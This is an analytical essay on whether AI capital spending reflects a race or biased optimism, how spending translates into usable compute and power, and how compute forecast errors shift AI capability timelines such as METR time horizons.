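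Even a long run of forecast errors would be hard to interpret if growth depends on rare jumps. Wachter and Wachter assume a 4% chance of another jump each year after 2030, so their average forecast of AI-sector growth is about 7% a year. But in a year without a jump, the sector doesn't grow at all in their model, which makes a rational forecast too high in 24 years out of 25. No further jump occurs in 44% of their simulations to 2050, and in those the forecaster is too optimistic every year for two decades.

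Surveys could help more, because extrapolators should report high expected returns just before actual returns turn out low. Greenwood and Shleifer found this pattern in the American stock market, but their study and the one of finance chiefs both predate the AI boom. Repeating them now would require forecasts specifically about AI and several years of results. Other evidence on share prices is less favorable to extrapolation. Wang and Chen cite a study by Greenwood and colleagues in which a sharp run-up in an industry's share prices predicted a higher chance of a crash but not necessarily lower average returns. The same pattern would appear if investors knew about the risk of a crash and accepted it.

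Insiders' trades are a natural test because executives who secretly doubted their own forecasts would have a reason to sell shares. Neither the BIS race model nor Wachter and Wachter's calculation uses such data. Companies' transactions in their own shares are ambiguous evidence. Alphabet's share sale this year could mean that executives thought the price was too high, or only that the company needed cash for building.

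The test in the last row of the table would separate a race from shared optimism most directly, if researchers could find suitable companies. Smaller data center owners are the obvious candidates, but they don't suit it well because Elon Musk's xAI is itself competing to build the best models, and neoclouds build largely for customers who are in the race. Spending by these companies is growing faster than at the five giants. Wachter and Wachter estimate that neoclouds and xAI together spent $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025, and their slides imply about $88 billion for 2026, counting two more companies.

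Companies that only use AI would be a better test of whether optimism or a race explains investment. In the survey that Bajarin reviewed, technology chiefs greatly overestimated how soon companies like theirs would adopt AI, though few of them could hope to dominate the AI market. That suggests optimism without a race, but the survey covers adoption plans rather than spending. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that American companies' equipment investment would have shrunk in late 2025 without AI. This instead fits a race among a few companies better than general optimism about business, which should have raised other investment too.

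The accounts can also be true together, and a race makes errors in beliefs more costly. If the five companies in the simple contest overestimated the value of AI by 20%, they would invest 467 instead of 324 and receive 432, turning a combined gain of 36 into a loss of 35.

### Why a bust would not settle the question

A collapse in AI spending could mean that companies had extrapolated, but Wachter and Wachter's model produces a collapse even when nobody makes a mistake. With a 50% chance of a jump ahead, the best amount of equipment rises by 78% before anyone knows whether the jump will come. In the version of the model without building delays, companies spend $1,715 billion in 2028 to prepare. If no jump comes in 2029, they spend $741 billion that year, a fall of 57%. The model gives a 25% chance that neither of the two possible jumps arrives.

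A bust would still be some evidence of bias. Suppose biased and accurate beliefs are equally likely beforehand, and a bust has a 75% chance if beliefs are biased and a 25% chance if they are accurate. A bust should then raise the probability of bias from 50% to 75%. If a race among well-informed companies made a bust 50% likely even with accurate beliefs, the same bust would raise the probability of bias only to 60%. Continued growth would not prove that beliefs had been accurate, since a biased forecaster can be lucky.

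Past investment booms do not settle whether biased beliefs are driving the AI boom. BIS compares it with the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dot-com boom. In each, a real breakthrough attracted more money than it could repay, and the reversal caused a recession. But people remember these episodes as manias partly because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often investment booms end that way. Competitive races and reasonable bets could also have contributed to all four booms.

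Better evidence of biased beliefs would come from what people could have known before the bust. The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days was a mistake regardless of the later telecom collapse, because people could have refuted it at the time. For AI, the equivalent would be a forecast that contradicted figures the forecasters already had, such as a lab's own revenue or the rental prices of its chips.

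## From dollars to usable compute

Turning a spending forecast into a forecast of the computing power that AI timelines depend on also requires forecasts of prices, delivery times, power supplies and the share of compute that the leading labs will control. Errors in these can make the compute forecast poor even when the spending forecast is accurate, or largely cancel out a big error in the spending forecast.

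### The conversion

The computing power that companies buy in a year depends on three numbers:

$$Q_t = \frac{S_t\,a_t}{p_t}$$

Here $S_t$ is total capital spending, $a_t$ is the share of it that buys accelerators, and $p_t$ is the price of one H100e. If companies spend $1 trillion, 40% of it goes to accelerators, and an H100e costs $12,500, they buy 32 million H100e. The price has to cover the same things as the share. Epoch AI's chip prices leave out servers, networks and buildings, so dividing the whole $1 trillion by a chip price would overestimate purchases at 80 million.

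Two more equations lead from purchases to the compute that the leading developers can use:

$$K_t = (1-\delta_t)\,K_{t-1} + D_t, \qquad C_t = s_t\,K_t$$

$K_t$ is the stock of working chips in H100e, $\delta_t$ is the share that owners retire during the year, and $D_t$ is the new compute that goes into service, including some that companies bought the year before. $C_t$ is the leading labs' compute and $s_t$ is their share of the stock. Chips need electricity, so $K_t$ cannot exceed the power available at data centers divided by the power each H100e needs. These relations hold whatever anyone believes, so people who disagree about future compute must disagree about at least one of the numbers in them.

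Suppose that spending turns out 40% below the forecast, but an H100e also costs 30% less than expected. Companies spend $240 billion on accelerators at $8,750 each and get 27.4 million H100e, which is only 14% below the forecast:

$$\frac{1-0.40}{1-0.30} \approx 0.86$$

SemiAnalysis's November revision was of this kind. It cut 2030 spending far more than silicon area, according to 456X Semi-AI. After one bad year, the shortfall in the working stock is smaller still. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's chips make up 60% of it, so buying 14% fewer of them leaves the stock about 9% smaller than it would have been.

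Hyperscaler capex has grown about 70% a year, and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the compute purchased should grow about 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3). But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold in 2025. Companies may have spent a larger share of capex on accelerators, chip prices may have fallen faster than usual, or other buyers may have increased their purchases faster than the hyperscalers did. Anyone forecasting compute from capex has to decide which of these will continue.

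### Paying more for the same servers

Higher spending doesn't always buy more compute. In August TrendForce expected capex at nine American and Chinese companies to grow 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. By October it expected 106% and 60%, which makes the 2027 total about 11% higher. 金融界's *TrendForce：预计2026年全球CSP资本支出总额逾9570亿美元 明年续增60%* (2026) attributes the higher 2027 growth rate to more expensive servers, shortages that are pushing up component prices, and some suppliers wanting customers to pay in advance.

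If prices are also 11% higher than TrendForce assumed in August, the companies will get no more computing power for the extra money. Prepayment also raises 2027 spending without adding to that year's deliveries, because buyers pay earlier than they otherwise would. A forecaster who converted the new spending total to compute at the old price would overestimate how much will be built.

TrendForce raised its 2026 capex forecast much more than its forecast for AI server shipments. In early August, it expected the nine companies' capex to grow about 90% and worldwide AI server shipments to grow nearly 31%, according to DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). By October, it had raised these forecasts to 106% and 32.2%. For 2027, it expects shipments to grow almost 36% and their value to grow more than 90%, so the average AI server would cost about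 40% more than in 2026.

Memory accounts for much of the increase. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that contract prices for server memory will rise about 270% this year, and that memory will take 47% of the nine companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If capex is 100 in 2026 and 150 in 2027, those shares imply that spending on memory rises from 47 to 102 while spending on everything else falls from 53 to 48. The direction of this shift is more believable than its size, because at 68% the companies would spend about $940 billion on memory, more than 80% of the value TrendForce expects for all servers sold worldwide in 2027, which would leave very little for processors.

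Because of this price surge, forecasters who underestimated AI capex were partly underestimating prices, so their errors about computing power were smaller than their errors about dollars. TrendForce raised its forecast of 2026 capex growth four times this year, from 61% to 106%. In May, TrendForce (2026) attributed about $25 billion of Microsoft's then-planned $190 billion in spending to higher component prices. Extending 2026's capex growth into later years would mean assuming that memory prices keep soaring.

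Better chips explain part of the higher price per server, so counting servers understates the growth of compute. For example, Broadcom shipped about 65% more Google TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total compute doubled to 2 million H100 equivalents because the newer chips are more powerful, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### Chips that companies have bought but not switched on

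Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips start work one quarter after the sale, and about 12 million if they take two quarters. CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But the delay after a sale may be longer than installation, because Nvidia may record the sale when its chips reach a server maker, before the cloud company has them.

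A constant delay lowers the amount of running compute without changing its growth rate, but a lengthening delay slows growth. If sales tripled over a year while the delay went from one quarter to two, running compute would grow only about 2.3-fold. Someone measuring only running compute might think demand had weakened, even if the slowdown came from builders waiting for electricians.

Chip retirement hardly matters now but could matter a great deal later. Epoch AI puts the typical life of a chip at three to six years and does not subtract retired chips from its totals. While cumulative sales triple every year, chips more than three years old make up less than 4% of all chips ever sold. If cumulative sales grew by only 25% a year for three years, chips that old would make up about half. Leaving out retirements is therefore reasonable in an estimate for 2026 but not in a forecast of a mature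 industry.

### The AI 2027 forecast against the record

*AI 2027* is a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. Its supplement *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027.

Dean got this rate by multiplying two other growth rates. Dean expected chips to do 1.35 times as much work per unit of area each year as the year before, which extended a historical trend measured by Epoch AI and fitted what was known of Nvidia's coming products. The area of AI chips produced would grow 1.65-fold a year. For that figure, Dean assumed that the factories that stack memory and join it to processors would double their output every year, then subtracted an allowance for more difficult manufacturing.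 TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix were planning for growth of about 1.6-fold. The forecast therefore extrapolated a past trend in chip performance but based production on suppliers' capacity.

The table compares it with Epoch AI's estimates. The 2024 figures are calculated from Epoch AI's finding that the stock tripled in 2025. The 2026 and 2027 figures assume that the compute sold each year keeps growing 2.5-fold, the rate Epoch AI has measured in quarterly sales since 2024.

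| End of year | Dean's forecast (million H100e) | Sold, on Epoch AI's figures | Running, if installation takes a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 | about 7 | |
| 2025 | 18 | about 20 | about 16 |
| 2026 | 40 | about 53 | about 42 |
| 2027 | 100 | about 137 | about 108 |

Dean's figure for 2025 was close, partly because two errors offset each other. The starting estimate for 2024 was too high, and the projected growth for 2025 was about 2.1-fold, while Epoch AI found threefold growth. Neither error is certain, because Epoch AI's ranges are wide. The forecast could still hold if growth slowed considerably, because even twofold growth in yearly sales would bring companies' total purchases to about 100 million H100e by the end of 2027.

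The forecast's spending projections were much less accurate. Dean projected $600 billion of AI data center spending in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Goldman Sachs expects global AI investment to pass $1 trillion this year, though that figure may include more kinds of spending. If both the compute and the dollar estimates are right, a unit of compute costs much more than Dean assumed, and anyone judging the compute forecast by its dollar figures would have thought it far too low.

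Comparing two of Epoch AI's headline growth rates can make the slowdown look sharper than it has been. Emberson estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, whereas the newer 2.5-fold rate is for quarterly sales. When growth in sales slows, growth in the stock slows more gradually. On the table's assumptions, the stock of chips sold grows threefold in 2025, 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027.

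Later projections allow for a slowdown. The *Compute Forecast* for Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's place in AI, projects growth slowing from 3.4-fold a year historically to about 2.2-fold today and 1.25-fold by 2031. The main reason is a shortage of ASML's most advanced machines. The forecast puts AI computing at about 370 gigawatts by 2031, whereas the AI Futures Project's earlier projection was 435 gigawatts by 2030.

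Europe 2031 also checked its total against physical limits. About 700 of these machines should exist by 2031, and if half their capacity went to AI, they could produce chips for 390 to 430 gigawatts from 2026 onward. Dean had expected a similar limit after 2027, when a shortage of factory capacity would cut annual growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold. Limits like these keep a forecast from extrapolating growth indefinitely, but they can change, because ASML and the chip factories base their expansion partly on forecasts of AI demand.

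### How much the leading labs get

The leading developers' compute needs an estimate separate from the world's stock, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) provides one.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.3–2.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.0–2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.8–1.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 0.6–1.6 |
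| SpaceXAI | 0.6 | 0.55–0.7 |

Together they used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably running. OpenAI's figure is based on its own disclosures of electrical capacity, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this capacity into H100e using the specifications of the chips OpenAI probably rents. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders do not know how their parent companies divide chips among the labs, cloud customers, and the systems that choose ads and posts.

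Dean expected the leading company's compute to grow about 40-fold by the end of 2027, with the world's stock growing tenfold and the company's share of it fourfold. This looks reasonable so far. For the second half of 2025, Dean gave the leading company 9% of 18 million H100e, or about 1.6 million, which is very close to the estimate for OpenAI.

Growth that comes from a larger share cannot last. Epoch AI works through an example in which two labs together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five, after which they can grow no faster than the industry. Until then, a rising share can hide slower growth in the total. If the world's stock grew only 1.8-fold in a year but the labs' share rose from 20% to 28%, their compute would still grow 2.5-fold. A forecaster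 who extended that 2.5-fold growth would be treating a temporary rise in share as permanent.

Labs also divide their compute among several uses. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and running its products. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments, and less went to final training runs. Dean expected the leading company to use about 40% of its compute for training runs until 2027, and 20% by the end of that year.

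The H100e measures peak arithmetic, which suits training, but the speed of a chip's memory often matters more when a model is answering users. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute, the basis of the H100e, grew 2.6-fold. An accurate forecast of H100e could therefore still greatly underestimate how many agents companies can run.

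### Power needs its own forecast

Companies can pay for chips and still lack the electricity to run them. Grid connections take seven to ten years in several American metropolitan areas, and a transformer may take more than a year to arrive. Epoch AI notes that a data center draws roughly twice its chips' rated power, because servers, networks and cooling also need electricity.

Dean's forecast was less accurate on power than on compute. It predicted that AI data centers would use 15 gigawatts in 2025, or about 0.8 kilowatts per H100e. Europe 2031 puts the world total at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, and OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts and 1.7 million H100e work out to about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e. Part of the difference comes from less efficient hardware. Europe 2031 calculates that China has about 11.5% of the world's AI compute measured in gigawatts but only about 5% measured in H100e.

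Efficiency is improving, so a given power supply runs more compute each year. Epoch AI found that the record power capacity of a single data center has doubled every ten months and the record computing capacity every seven months, which implies about 40% more compute per watt each year. Where power is scarce, owners have a reason to replace old chips before they wear out, which would raise the retirement rate used to convert dollars into compute.

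In spring 2026 a claim spread that half of the data center capacity due to open in the United States that year would be late or canceled. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traces the claim to a Bloomberg article that used data from the research firm Sightline Climate. Sightline expected about 12 gigawatts to open in 2026 and found only about 5 gigawatts under construction.

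Knuhtsen and colleagues, who work on SemiAnalysis's data center forecasts, object that Sightline missed many real sites and included projects that nobody could have finished in 2026. They report that satellite images show the two largest hyperscalers alone with more than 5 gigawatts under construction. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for sites they rent.

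A steady forecast isn't necessarily accurate, and SemiAnalysis has a financial interest in the answer because it sells its data center model. But its objection about the unfinished projects is convincing. One developer announced a 5-gigawatt campus whose first 300 megawatts would open in 2026, but satellite images later showed no construction. A careful forecaster would never have counted that project, so delaying it could not reduce the compute expected in 2026.

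Some delays are real. A New Jersey site for the neocloud Nebius was supposed to have 100 megawatts by the end of 2025 but had about 25 in mid-December. Oracle told investors in June to expect a large New Mexico campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect first power in 2029 because the site lacks a gas pipeline. Microsoft's October cut to its 2026 capex also suggests that delays affected 2026 more than a change of a few percent in forecasts would imply.

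The difference between these accounts matters for compute. With the stock growing 2.5-fold a year, delaying a tenth of the year's new capacity past year-end would leave the year-end stock 6% lower, and delaying half would leave it 30% lower.

### Announcements, chips and construction sites

Requests to connect large new users to American power grids passed half a terawatt by December 2025 and a full terawatt by June 2026, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. If they kept growing at that rate for another year, they would reach four terawatts, about three times the country's generating capacity. Most requests are speculative, since a developer can file one before finding money, customers or equipment. A forecast that extrapolates from them is therefore based largely on developers' hopes, which grow fastest when everyone expects a boom.

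Trends in requests to connect to the grid can be a poor guide to demand, as Texas shows. In April 2026 the state's grid operator was reviewing more than 410 gigawatts of requests, although demand on its grid has never exceeded about 85 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis considers 311 gigawatts of the requests phantom demand, but the remaining 100 or so still exceeds the grid's record demand. Speculative filings slowed after Texas began to require a study fee of at least $100,000 and proof that the developer controls the land. A forecaster watching only the queue could have mistaken that slowdown for falling demand.

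Chip counts are based on equipment that somebody paid for, so they reflect far less wishful thinking. They are also slow to show a downturn, because chips ordered earlier keep arriving after buyers lose confidence. A trend line fitted to chip sales is wrong when it overstates how long growth will last.

Construction sites give earlier warning, but only a short way ahead. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Builders have taken the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years, so most of the sites that will open in 2029 do not exist yet. A forecast that added up only visible construction would always show growth ending in about two years, however strong demand was. It would therefore be too low for later years, when a forecast based on announcements is probably too high.

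Forecasters looking further ahead have to judge which announcements to believe. Europe 2031 assumes that European developers will build most of the AI data centers they have announced, which would raise the continent's capacity from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 gigawatts in 2031. It acknowledges that some of these projects will fail and that its list leaves out unannounced ones. SemiAnalysis applies a stricter test, treating a project as likely to go ahead once the developer has secured at least two, and preferably all three, of land, power and permits. Few speculative projects pass this test, but a project that passes can still be years late, as with Oracle's campus in New Mexico.

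## What an error in compute does to AI timelines

A data center campus that opens two years late delays AI progress only to the extent that progress depends on compute, and most timeline models assume it depends heavily. These models use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. A method that needs half as many operations for the same result doubles effective compute. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute an AI system would need to reach some milestone, then projects when a developer will have that much.

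In such a model, an error in the growth rate of compute matters much more than an error in its level. In the earlier example, one year of spending 40% below forecast left the world's stock of chips about 9% smaller than expected. With that shortfall, a stock that grows 2.5-fold a year reaches any given size about five weeks late. Even a stock half the expected size would be only nine months behind. But if the stock grows about 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, which is half the forecast rate on a logarithmic scale, it takes ten years to grow as much as the forecaster expected in five.

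### When ability follows compute

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability by time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert working time, on which the model would succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of frontier models doubled about every seven months, and developers' compute also grew exponentially.

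Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to the horizon if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $Y$ is the 50% time horizon, $C$ is training compute, $A$ is the multiplier for better algorithms, and $E$ is the compute that researchers use for experiments. More experiments speed up the search for better algorithms, and a positive $\beta$ makes each further percentage gain harder to find.

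Dividing the second equation by $A$ shows that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to $A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$. That rate can stay constant only if $A^{\beta}$ grows as fast as $E^{\lambda}$, so in the long run the growth rate of $A$ is $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of $E$. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate $g$, the horizon grows at

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

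where $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so in this model $\gamma$ must have been constant over those years. If it stays constant, the growth rate of the horizon will remain proportional to that of compute.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate $\gamma$ at about 0.45 and use about 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$. With those values, the horizon doubles about every seven months if compute grows fourfold a year. If compute grows twofold a year, which is half that rate on a logarithmic scale, the horizon doubles about every 14 months.

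To test whether $\gamma$ is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. On logarithmic axes, the horizon rose roughly linearly with compute over about four orders of magnitude but leveled off somewhat for the largest models. They inferred most of these horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

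The projection uses OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumes that a dollar will keep buying more computing at the historical rate. In this projection, OpenAI's compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly afterward. AI systems reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as a simple extension of the trend would suggest. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

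The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. If compute growth falls to $1/r$ of its old rate at date $s$, a milestone that the old trend placed at a later date $T$ slips by

$$(T-s)(r-1)$$

If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the end of that year comes a year late, and one due at the end of 2030 comes three years late. A milestone due before 2028 doesn't move. Models can do a task half the time before they can do it 80% of the time, so the slowdown delays the 80% milestone more.

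The seven years therefore depend on a company's forecast of its own spending, which can change quickly. Kim reports that OpenAI told investors in April 2026 that it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030. If it reached that figure at the end of 2030, its power capacity would have grown about 1.7-fold a year, down from threefold in 2024 and 2025. With the yearly gain in compute per watt included, its compute would grow about 2.4-fold a year instead of fourfold. A seven-month doubling time would then lengthen to about 11 months, a milder slowdown than Whitfill and colleagues assumed.

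They also checked two of their simplifications. Adding human researchers to the model changed little, with halved compute growth cutting horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Letting $\gamma$ decline as compute grows, as the leveling off among the largest models suggests, made the delays much longer. A one-week horizon was delayed by seven years instead of two.

### Longer waits for larger projects

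Whitfill and colleagues based their projected slowdown in compute growth on OpenAI's plans. Epoch AI had argued earlier in 2025 that a slowdown would come anyway, because each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds roughly a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the model trained on it. A lab can rent a few hundred chips within days, but if it needs tens of millions, it may have to wait for a new chip factory.

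| Main constraint | Lab's investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

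The argument also depends on investors being cautious. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so Epoch expected investors to expand in steps and wait for each step's results before paying for the next. Longer lead times delay those results, which slows the whole sequence.

OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and its stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch put the date at around 2035. This five-year shift depends heavily on how the delays add up. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little under two tenfold increases, so one extra year per increase would delay the date by only about two years. Epoch got five years because it let the delays accumulate. It also acknowledged that lead times might lengthen only half as fast as it assumed, and that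 permitting or political pressure could shorten them. xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days.

So far the labs' compute has grown faster than this argument implied. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's compute grew 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.4-fold in 2025. Part of that growth came from OpenAI's rising share of the world's chips, and Epoch had expected training compute to keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two even if growth in the total stock of chips slowed. Growth through 2026 is therefore weak evidence about the prediction for 2030.

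But buyers have reacted to long lead times differently than Epoch AI expected. Rather than wait for results, Anthropic has signed commitments worth hundreds of billions of dollars years ahead. Ordering earlier can keep compute growing despite long lead times. Epoch concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. The November cuts to spending forecasts for 2028 and later, which SemiAnalysis attributed partly to tighter financing and delayed sites, fit Epoch's argument about lead times better than anything in 2025 did.

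### What a year of results shows

Time horizons have grown faster in 2026 than the seven-month doubling trend. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The table adds earlier estimates from METR, Ajeya Cotra (a forecaster at METR) and The Decoder.

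| Model | Estimate dates from | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week | |

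From 40 hours, a one-month horizon is about two doublings away. Models would reach it in mid-2027 at the current pace, and in early 2028 at the old seven-month pace. If the doubling time lengthened to 14 months immediately, they would reach it in spring 2029, about four years before the date Whitfill and colleagues gave under their slowdown scenario. Their forecast could be right about the effect of a slowdown and still be far too late, because it started from too short a horizon.

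ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move individual time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that would shift a milestone by about four months. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the reanalysis could not rule out that METR's more skilled testers took on the harder tasks, which could bias the trend itself.

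Multiplying the horizon by a given factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This casts doubt on using a single $\gamma$ for the whole period, because the horizon would have grown faster than models' underlying ability between 2 and 30 minutes. This effect cannot explain the fast growth of 2026, when the leading models were far past 30 minutes.

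Extrapolations of the horizon have been wrong in both directions. In January, Cotra extended the long-run trend, allowed for a recent speedup, and forecast a horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By March, she considered that much too low and guessed over 100 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A horizon of one work week in November is close to her January 80th percentile and well below her revised guess. She may have revised too far in response to one strong result, though METR's new tasks differ from the old ones and another model could appear before the year ends.

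A timeline model from the group behind *AI 2027* has changed even more. At launch, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, partly because it predicted less help from AI before that point. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire human software staff, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The horizon seemed to be doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5.

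Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two ways to estimate the effective compute an automated coder needs, one based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and the other on revenue. Revenue forecasts also drive chip orders, so a forecaster who overestimated the labs' sales could overestimate both how much compute the labs will have and how close they are to an automated coder.

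In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the best human researchers without AI. Their main new evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large below 4%.

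If they are right, this milestone would come before the slowdown, so errors in the compute forecasts for 2028 to 2030 would hardly affect it. Otherwise the date depends on assumptions that nobody can yet check. METR has pointed out that changing a single parameter, how much easier each doubling of the horizon is than the one before, could move the model's date for an automated coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

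### Can ability grow while compute slows?

The horizon has recently grown faster than compute. A 3.6-month doubling time means tenfold growth a year. Under the proportional rule, that would require compute to grow more than tenfold a year, far faster than OpenAI's compute grew in 2025.

One explanation is a temporary boost from training methods. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 analysis, forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizable share of the labs' compute and could no longer grow so much faster than the total. Growth had already sped up before then. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

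Alternatively, software progress may no longer depend so closely on compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, though their 95% interval is about twofold to 37-fold. Their model ties this progress to experimental compute, so compute growth and software progress slow together. The table separates the two, using their value of $\gamma$ and starting from compute growth of 3.9-fold a year, which reproduces the seven-month trend.

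| Case | Compute growth per year | Software progress per year | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 3.9-fold | 3.5-fold | 7 months |
| Compute growth halves, and software slows with it | 2.0-fold | 1.9-fold | 14 months |
| Compute growth halves, but software keeps its pace | 2.0-fold | 3.5-fold | 9 months |
| Compute growth halves, and software progress doubles | 2.0-fold | 12.5-fold | 6 months |

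Growth rates are again on a logarithmic scale. On these figures, software progress would need to be only about 1.5 times as fast to fully offset the halving of compute growth.

AI systems that do research could provide that speed. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed the pace of AI progress itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes its conclusion as roughly twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the gain probably due to AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of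 the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not labor, limits research. This rules out a takeoff driven by software alone, so their paper cannot help decide how far such a speedup could go. They also say that their forecasts hold only until one begins. Their seven-year delay is therefore conditional, and it is not a forecast for a reader who expects AI researchers to replace scarce human ones.

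But AI researchers also need compute. Spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI, so each new gain in research labor uses more of the chips that experiments also need. A July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that even millions of automated researchers might not speed up progress in proportion to their number, because many of them cannot usefully work at the same time.

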